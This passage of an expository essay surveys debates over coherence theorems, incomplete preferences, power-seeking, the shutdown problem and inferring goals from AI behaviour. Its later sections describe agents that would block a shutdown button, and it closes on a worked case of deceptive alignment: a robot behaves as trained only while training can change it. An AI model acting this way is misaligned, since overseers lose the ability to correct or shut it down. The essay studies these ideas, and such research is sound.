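An obvious fix is to make utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, so that no history can have high utility just for being that particular history, but Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found in 2019 that this excludes sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't settle whether you have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

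Another problem with the repair is that no series of choices can show that a ranking of states is inconsistent, because strictly speaking nobody ever returns to the same state. When Ana has A for the second time, she is a little older and remembers three trades. We ignore such differences because they seem unimportant to us. Ngo's point is that no axiom prevents a machine from caring about them, or about the exact timing of leaves rustling in the wind.

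Beliefs make things worse, because a machine with imperfect information only has to do what it believes to be best, and we can explain almost any action by supposing that it started with strange enough beliefs. One could require its beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no agreement on what that means. Ngo also noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences at one time between hypothetical gambles with known probabilities, whereas the argument about AI concerns how a machine behaves over time, in a world where it doesn't know the probabilities and gets only one history.

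A reader of Ngo's essay proposed a better repair. We could treat two histories as the same outcome unless some person, machine or other optimizing process in our world is likely to care about the difference. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot performs, so all such sequences count as one outcome, and no utility function can rank the one it performed above the rest. This is a good way to make the claim about consistent AI mean something. Ngo replied that it depends on facts about which goals we expect to find in the world, and that coherence arguments don't help much once we rely on such facts. He preferred to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and to speak instead of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

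### Grace's parked cars

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, had two answers to Shah. The first was that even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it could make some behaviour much more likely, which is what matters for predicting AI.

Grace's second answer is the clearest statement of mentalism in this debate. She argues that behaviour isn't consistent just because an observer can describe it as consistent. In her view, coherence arguments constrain a combination of behaviour and "internal features", meaning the preferences and beliefs a creature actually has. Suppose a creature called Alex is twitching on the ground. Some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. But suppose Alex also has real preferences and beliefs, and a conflict among them causes the twitches. If Alex can notice the conflict and fix it, it has a reason to, and it will then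 stop twitching. We would not have predicted this from the utility function we invented to fit the twitches.

Her more realistic case is a shopping program. It buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades for 7 dollars to a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays 6 dollars for morning classes that its customer can't attend. Perhaps it wanted to make exactly these purchases, or likes prices whose prime factors have a large sum. But suppose it contains separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Then it is losing money for nothing by its own standards, which gives it or its makers a reason to change how it weighs them.

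Grace knows that people often define preferences by behaviour, and she uses an example of two parked cars to show that there can be more to preferences than that. The couple in the first car are enjoying sitting there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the first to stay where it is and the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

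The cars, like the engineer's two programs, show that two things can behave alike for now but differ inside in a way that affects what they do later. They are less helpful for working out what to look for in a machine. We understand the second car because we already know what it is for a person to want to swim, but with Alex, somebody would first have to find the parts that disagree.

Grace guesses that once such a conflict is resolved, the creature will be like its old self but less conflicted. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop a passion for one exact sequence of trades or for something unrelated. It will also waste less. A company that keeps changing its chief executive, and tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut them the next, makes little progress on either plan. So she thinks that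 pressure towards consistency is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively, and at least weakly towards danger.

She is modest about how strong it is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make Allais's choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists roughly what has to be true before a creature reforms itself:

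1. It can detect the inconsistency.
2. The likely losses are large enough for it to bother.
3. The prospect of loss makes it want to become consistent.
4. It is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition isn't trivial, because Ana could see the 3 dollars either as wasted or as the price of three swaps, each of which she wanted. Her preferences support both views, and the axioms don't determine which she should act on. Grace assumes for her argument that such a creature would want to reform, but says this isn't clear to her.

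She also concedes that if a creature has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the arguments don't obviously apply to it. Its makers may still have a reason to change it, but that reason comes from their own preferences. For example, if you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball and your AI buys you one for 15, you and the AI together could have done better.

### Having goals weakly and strongly

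Shah commented under AI Impacts' repost of Grace's essay that he had meant something different from what she was answering. He explained himself in the comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum that had also republished the essay. He thought the argument worked if we assume that a machine cares about things, probably fairly simple ones, but then we have assumed that it has goals. He was attacking the idea that we can start from a machine's intelligence, add von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and conclude that it must care about something. He had heard people reason in effect that a superintelligent machine will be rational, will therefore satisfy the axioms, and will therefore seize resources and kill everyone.

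Shah thought that an advanced AI would probably care about things, but that this depends on how people build it. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions from a store of specialist knowledge) that would not care about anything. He also thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

Grace then proposed a distinction that both accepted. A machine has goals weakly if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments may give a machine that has goals weakly a reason to have them strongly. But they don't show that an intelligent machine has goals even weakly, and Shah considered this the weak point in the case for worrying about AI. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested that "entail" would make Shah's meaning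 clearer than "imply", which people often take to mean "make likely". The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists the essay as "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior".

So the two agreed only by granting that the machine has something for the pressure to act on. Ngo complained that Grace had left out the hardest part, which is saying what the internal features are. In a footnote, she suggests that something inside a creature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo read this as a definition by behaviour, open to the same objection as before. I think that is a little harsh, because Grace is talking about a part of the creature that produces the behaviour, and an engineer could look for such a part and alter it. But he is right that she gives no way to recognize one.

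Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a computer game, where a character dies when the points run out. One can prove theorems about health points, for example that more are always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points are related to health, but it doesn't follow that a person has any. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he would be delighted by a theorem showing that doctors who must decide whom to treat first do best if they assign health points. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for that, but he worried about someone then trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, since the number contains no information about cells, tissues or metabolism. He thought people were making much the same mistake when coherence theorems led them to design AI by reasoning about its utility function.

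## Whether avoiding exploitation makes an AI an expected utility maximizer, 2023–2026

Shah and Grace disagreed about what follows if an advanced AI chooses as if it maximized expected utility. In 2023 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales asked whether an advanced AI will choose that way. Both rejected the usual argument that it must do so to avoid losing things it values. But they disagree about the completeness axiom, partly because they mean different things by "preference".

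### What the theorems say about losses

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the claim that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better by the agent's own standards. Writers on AI often say that theorems prove this claim, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them states it.

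Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's credences break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But these arguments restrict only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

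That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they rely on assumptions about how the agent will choose. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so Thornley concentrates on the argument for completeness.

### The egg and the album

Suppose Ana can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, it is hard to see how her lack of preference differs from indifference, since she will pick one anyway.

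Thornley answers with a test. If Ana is indifferent between two jars that each hold ten dollar bills, she will prefer whichever jar we add a dollar to. But if we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference between the egg and the album. In that case she wasn't indifferent between them, because if she had been, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) had already reviewed the reasons for modeling people and artificial agents with such gaps.

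The money pump for completeness involves three options: the egg with a dollar (A+), the egg alone (A), and the album (B). Ana prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them.

1. Ana has A+. We offer her B in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer A+.
2. She now has B. We offer her A in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer B.

She ends up with the egg alone when she could have kept the egg and the dollar, even if she knew about both offers in advance. But her preferences didn't require her to accept. Thornley proposes that she never take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg and the dollar when she took the album, and the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar. So she keeps the album, even though she still doesn't prefer it to the egg.

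The rule never forces her to take the thing she likes less, but the proof of this assumes that she knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between C and D. She prefers C to D, but the rule forbids C because it is worse than X. If her strict preferences are transitive, D is worse than X too. She would have known at the start that giving up X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept X.

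The rule doesn't prevent every kind of loss. Suppose Ana has A, and we will offer to swap it for B and then to swap B for A+. The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Thornley points out that such an agent would refuse B and so never get the extra dollar. Thornley's own rule, read literally, also allows Ana to refuse B, because she hasn't turned anything down before then. To be sure of avoiding dominated strategies, she also has to look ahead and reject any plan that is worse than another available plan.

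Gustafsson has a stronger version of the money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose. This version assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the choices still ahead. Thornley replies that even if this is true of rationality, a prediction about AI needs a different assumption, that advanced machines will in fact ignore options they have turned down. He sees no reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects them from exploitation.

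### Objections from the comments

Some commenters on Thornley's essay objected to its title. They thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously about coherence and that nobody had claimed an AI would obey the axioms in every trivial case. Thornley replied that they could use the term as they liked, but that the claim about dominated strategies was still false.

Another commenter found a mistake in the rule. Suppose Ana turns down 40 dollars for a gamble she prefers, and wins nothing. If someone then offers her 39 dollars, she must refuse under the rule, because 39 dollars is worse than the 40 she turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new about the outcome in the meantime. A third commenter expected an AI that can reflect to work out whether the egg or the album is worth more to it, since thinking takes little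 effort. That may happen, but the commenter's argument assumes that the question has an answer.

The most important objection here came from a commenter called Lucius, who argued that decision theory is about what agents do and that "agents are black boxes" to it. On his view, if an agent with a good memory and gaps in its preferences never makes a losing series of trades, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences and so counts as one in decision theory.

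Thornley answered that an agent which pays for a series of swaps that returns it to its original ice cream flavour has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. The coherence argument is supposed to predict whether the agent will change, so anyone using it has to specify what the agent's preferences are about. Thornley thinks that once we have done this, we can observe a gap in those preferences from the agent's behaviour, without examining its algorithm.

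Ana's case shows how. Suppose that on Monday she trades A+ for B and then refuses A. On Tuesday she starts afresh with B and trades it for A. If her utility depends only on what she ends up with, these choices require

u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(B),

which is impossible. An observer who wants to save completeness can treat "the egg after turning down the egg and a dollar" as a separate option. That is the kind of redescription Broome wanted to limit, and without a limit the coherence argument predicts nothing. Alternatively, the observer can suppose that Ana draws a new utility function each morning and maximizes it all day. Another commenter suggested this as a general description of agents with gaps, and Thornley thought that it roughly matched a known theorem.

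Thornley conceded that the evidence of an agent's incomplete preferences may disappear over time. If the agent never forgets, each option it turns down restricts what it can accept later. After a wide enough variety of choices, it has to act as if its preferences were complete, though this could take a very long time or never happen.

### Bales's three premises

Bales divides the argument about exploitation into three premises.

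- Exploitability: for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, one can lead an agent that violates it into a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: an AI at least roughly as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that the AI will act as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. The exploitability premise fails because nobody has found an argument that violating continuity makes an agent exploitable. Suppose a machine puts infinite disvalue on some disaster. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. The machine gets a little safety for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its behavior looks odd. Bales thinks we might drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

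Against the avoidance premise, he points out that successful organizations can be exploitable. Imagine a company board that decides by majority vote, with three members who rank three plans differently:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies in fierce competition have boards that decide by majority vote, so presumably the danger of exploitation is small or voting has other advantages.

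A fraudster can still use false information to rob an agent that obeys the axioms, and effort spent on consistency could have gone into learning about fraud or the stock market. An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason to hesitate before making it consistent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can make its successor consistent by reversing the last preference. But the successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers worse. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still finds it plausible that development will push AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximizer, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

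The informativeness premise fails because, as Shah argued, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Bales thinks we can repair the premise by arguing that advanced AI will have utility functions of a certain kind, such as simple ones. But then the argument depends on knowing something about the AI's goals in advance.

When Bales writes that an agent prefers A to B, he means that it would be disposed to choose A over B. He adds that this doesn't commit him to behaviorism, because he wants to predict what AI systems do and isn't ascribing mental states to them. His usage is like that of Beck's economist, who means one thing by "prefers" in her model and another when she orders wine.

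In a footnote, he uses this to explain why he and Thornley may reach different verdicts. He takes Thornley to be asking whether an AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility, whereas he is asking how to model its behaviour. He suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose. He doesn't say why, but one can easily construct a case in which the two questions have different answers.

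### A gap that no choice reveals

Suppose an engineer writes a program that picks delivery routes and scores each one for speed and safety. The program counts one route as better than another only if the first scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. If neither route is better, a separate step picks the faster one.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 6 | 3 |
| A | 5 | 3 |
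| B | 2 | 8 |

Route A+ is better than route A because it is slightly faster. When the program compares B with either of them, it finds neither route better, so its internal comparisons contain a gap of the kind Thornley describes. But the tie-breaking step always picks the other route over B. The program's choices are therefore complete and transitive, utilities of 3 for A+, 2 for A and 1 for B fit them, and nobody can use the gap to pump money out of the program.

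On Bales's reading, this program has complete preferences. A mentalist who identifies its preferences with the comparison of scores would call them incomplete. The difference matters if the engineer changes the tie-breaking step to pick the safer route. The program will then choose B over A+ and A, but will still choose A+ over A. An observer who knew only the utilities 3, 2 and 1 would have no reason to expect one of these preferences to be more stable than the others.

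A mentalist doesn't have to agree that there is a gap. Beck suggested that a person's preference might be the whole mechanism that produces her choices, and in this case that mechanism includes the tie-breaking step. So even people who agree that preferences are internal have to say which internal parts count before they can decide whether a machine's preferences are complete.

The case also limits Thornley's reply to Lucius. We can observe a gap from outside if the agent breaks ties differently on different occasions, as Ana does, but we would have to look inside an agent that always breaks them the same way.

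### Random goals and the pursuit of power

Philosophers who ask whether AI will seek power often start by assuming that it maximizes expected utility. Tarsney (2025) makes this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but doubts that exploitation arguments justify it. He defines such an agent only by its choices: for some function on final outcomes, it always follows a strategy that maximizes the function's expected value. He says the function describes the agent's final goals, the things it values for their own sake. He represents its instrumental goals, which it pursues as means, by how it is disposed to choose between situations.

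Since we don't know what an AI's goals will be, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no function in advance, though it must almost never produce one that values every outcome equally. He then compares situations by how much power they give the agent, meaning how wide a range of probabilities over outcomes it can bring about.

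For example, suppose one door leads to outcome x and another lets the agent choose between x and y. Ignoring ties, a random agent has a 50% chance of liking y better, in which case it takes the second door. Otherwise both doors are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second door, which gives it more power, 75% of the time.

If a situation widens the agent's range of possibilities in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small risk to reach it. But Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in this sense. He expects his results to be more useful for predicting the behavior of AI that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

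The utility function in these proofs summarizes an agent's choices, so a behaviorist can accept the proofs, but it must summarize those choices in terms of final outcomes. A function that rewards one exact series of twitches would not qualify unless the twitches counted as outcomes. Applying the proofs to a real AI also requires believing that a random draw of goals that treats all outcomes alike is a fair guess about the goals training will produce.

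Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a similar step in a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything in the rooms, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms, the agent will enter that room instead. The theorem implies that, whatever values the agent starts with, at least as many such swaps favour the room with more options as favour shutdown. Thorstad calls this "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them.

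His objection treats the values as a cause of the agent's behavior. A defender of the theorem could say that the swaps represent other agents we might easily have built. That may be true, but it depends on how training gives an agent its values, which the theorem doesn't address.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem supports the prediction that the agent will go there. If one replies that an intelligent agent would see that these states are all much alike, then the number of states is no guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown relied on that number. This is again a problem of option individuation, since whether Dreamland is one option or thousands depends on what the agent cares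 about.

Thorstad adds that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that an agent will seek power because power would serve one of its goals. It bears less on Tarsney, because Tarsney's utility function already covers everything that affects the agent's choices, including any scruples.

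### Incomplete preferences on purpose

Thornley has since tried to use incomplete preferences to make AI safer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains a theorem Thornley published in 2024 about an agent with a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers some prospect it expects if the button stays unpressed to some prospect it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. Completeness is not one of the six assumptions, so an agent with no preference either way might leave the button alone.

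One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens after it acts on the button, not about the act itself. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may likewise care whether it is disobeying a request. It may also take the request as evidence that staying on would be dangerous. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which the robot's objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. The robot's payoff in this game is an objective that designers would have to build in, so it is meant to guide the robot's choices, not just summarize them.

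In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. The researchers want them to be neutral about length, which they measure by

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that plays each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always extends the game scores 0. The researchers also measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

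Thorstad objects that this makes the agents worse at their job. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent plays each game half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, although it could collect 100 every time by always choosing the long game. It still gets a perfect usefulness score because it always collects the maximum for the length it plays. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

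The behavior Thorstad counts as a drawback is also the evidence that such an agent has a gap. An agent that was indifferent between the short and the long game would switch to the long one as soon as we added a coin to it. An agent that keeps randomizing however many coins we add passes Thornley's test with the egg and the dollar. The gap shows in this agent's choices, unlike in those of the program that always picks the faster route.

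Both measures depend only on how often the agent does various things, so "incomplete preferences" can be a summary of its behaviour in the grid. We can't tell from the scores whether the agent compares the two games and finds neither better, or has only learned to press the button half the time. Either mechanism could produce a perfect score, but an agent with only that habit might behave quite differently if we gave it another way to make the game longer.

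## Inferring an AI system's goals from behavior or from its insides, 2000–2026

Cullen and colleagues knew what they had rewarded their agents for, but people who study a system built by others, or who want a machine to learn what a person likes, usually know less. Since 2000, some machine learning researchers have tried to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Others look for goals in the computation that produces the behavior. Much of the economists' argument recurs here, except that an engineer can inspect a neural network and change any number in it.

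### Working back from actions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that a given policy maximizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method in 2000.

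Knowing the reward can be more useful than knowing the policy. Suppose a robot watches Ana drive to work. If it only copies her turns, it will get stuck when the city closes a bridge she uses, but if it has worked out that she wants to reach the office by nine, it can plan another route.

A constant reward fits every policy. If every action in every situation earns 0, all policies earn the same total, so Ana's route and driving in circles are both optimal. (Afriat had to exclude the same trivial case from his theorem.) Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy earns more than the alternatives by the widest margin. A constant reward has a margin of zero, so this method rules it out.

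Other ambiguities are harmless or go away with more data. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which route is best. If Ana's route is both the fastest and the prettiest, we can learn which matters more to her by watching her on roads where the fastest route is ugly. But all of this assumes that Ana drives optimally, given what she wants.

### When the agent may be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all her skill, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into her policy π, so p(R) = π. They also assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation, which is more than any economist has ever known.

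Suppose Ana drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. At least three pairs fit.

| Reward function | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Coffee, then tea |
| −1 for coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Coffee, then tea |
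| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list | Coffee, then tea |

In the first row, Ana is rational and gets what she wants. In the second, she is anti-rational and always gets what she likes least. In the third, she doesn't care. Every reward function fits her behavior, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores it and outputs coffee, then tea.

The sign flip in the second row works for any pair of planner p and reward function R, however realistic. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, since the two minus signs cancel.

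This matters if we want a machine to help Ana. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Suppose that under R the best thing the machine could do for her is worth 10, the worst is worth −10, and the machine does something worth 4. Its regret is 6. If her real reward function is −R, what it does is worth −4 and the best is still worth 10, so its regret is 14. Whatever the machine does, the two regrets add up to 20, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the general result that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

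### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

1. Given any pair that fits Ana, a short extra instruction ("run the planner on the reward") produces her policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
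2. Given her policy, a short extra instruction produces each of the three pairs in the table. So those pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Given a sensible pair, a short extra instruction flips both signs. So the sensible account of Ana is no simpler than the one on which she wants the opposite and always fails.

They also argue that the sensible pair is more complicated than those in the table, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, as they do about Allais's problem. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on the programming language,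 since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character.

Asking Ana what she wants doesn't solve the problem either. Her answers are also behavior, so a planner that makes her choose the worst drink can also make her say it is her favorite. Hausman had argued that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know the person's beliefs, and here we would also need to know what mistakes she makes.

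A functionalist can reply that a state that reliably moves the anti-rational Ana towards coffee is a preference for coffee, and that the −1 in the table is only an odd way of writing it down. This resolves the extreme cases but not the ordinary ones. When Ana pays 20 dollars for chocolates after writing down a high number, she may want them that much, or she may want them less and have let the number influence her. Her preferences help cause the purchase in both cases, so the functionalist's reply doesn't distinguish between them.

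Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need them too. They call these assumptions normative because no observation of behavior could supply them.

### What learning from human choices assumes

In practice, machine-learning researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. The standard model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

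exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose coffee has a utility of 1 and tea 0. With β = 0, Ana picks coffee half the time. With β = 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95%. Researchers use the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare answers from a language model, and a reward function fitted to their comparisons then guides its training.

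*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to revealed preference theory and objects to several of its assumptions. The most basic objection is that people's mistakes aren't random. A model that treats mistakes as random noise can account for Ana staying up too late one night in ten. But if she does it nine nights in ten and regrets it every morning, the model infers that she likes staying up late.

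They also think reward functions are poorly suited to representing much of what people want. The usual model adds up a reward for each moment, R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is the situation and a the action. The value of keeping a promise depends partly on the past, so the model can't reward it unless the description of the situation includes what the person promised. A single number also can't represent preferential gaps. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

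Utility functions over whole histories can account for promise-keeping, but Shah pointed out in discussing coherence arguments that they fit too wide a range of behavior. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or may just value that exact sequence of purchases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest complaint is that we learn too little from a preference even when we have inferred it correctly. Whether it is a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment, it doesn't explain why the person ranks one option above another. To predict what she would want in a new situation, we need to know her reasons. They therefore propose modeling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, combines the results as far as she can, and then decides. The proposal is mentalist because two people with the same ranking could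 have reached it through different values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest explaining mistakes by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. They think that this assumption, unlike simplicity, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It does count against the anti-rational account of Ana, in which she would have to work hard to find the worst option. But her choices fit both accounts equally well, so the assumption is itself a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend the assumption partly as a way to make sense of people as rational, which interpretivists also try to do.

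### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of whether an agent pursues a goal, and how strongly. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right. It can tell where the cheese is and runs one way. We want to know how well the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predicts where it runs, compared with guessing at random. The hypothesis doesn't say how competent the mouse is, so for each level of success we take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies have the Boltzmann form, with a different β for each level. We then use whichever of them predicts the mouse best. In general,

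MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is what it does, s is what it observes and n is the number of actions available. The average E is over what the policy π actually does, and we take the maximum over the predicting policies π′.

Suppose the mouse runs to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that runs at random has an MEG of 0.

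A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since the measure is meant to capture how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but it assumes that an agent which reliably avoids something isn't trying to get it.

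In an experiment on a small grid, researchers computed the best policy for reaching a goal area, then made the area larger. The policy's goal-directedness score for the goal they had set fell, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they used whichever utility function best predicted the policy. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular, which is a narrower goal than the one it was designed for.

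The measure also can't always distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow must be rated at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shah's problem by choosing which variables the goal may be about. If utility functions over the agent's own actions are allowed, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, so they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. Someone has to pick other variables, such as where the cheese ends up, and if the agent cares about something nobody thought of, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behavior in one set of situations and can change in another. For both reasons, they think studying a system's mechanism could have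 advantages, although in 2024 they considered behavioral methods more practical. They hope to combine the two by allowing utility functions over a network's internal states.

### The objective a system's own search uses

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does no such search, so it isn't an optimizer, although the person who designed it was.

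"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two objectives that a trained system may have. The behavioral objective is the one the system's behavior appears to optimize, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though it may be only to behave like a bottle cap. The learned objective, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, is the one the system's own search uses, so only an optimizer has one.

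Suppose we train a program to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The program may be searching for doors or for red things, and in training both lead to the same moves. We can find out which by giving it a maze with a blue door and a red ball. So far we don't need to look inside the program, because one more test is enough, as it was for the program that might have been comparing word counts.

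Their argument about deception is different. A robot starts in a corner of a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The robot knows that there are five runs and that training can change it only during the first two. It also knows that if it goes to B in either of those, training will replace its objective and it will go to A from then on.

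| Plan | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

The robot therefore goes to A twice, exactly like a robot whose learned objective is to reach A. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. An observer who infers the robot's objective from the two training runs will get it wrong, and more training runs won't help if the robot knows they are training runs.

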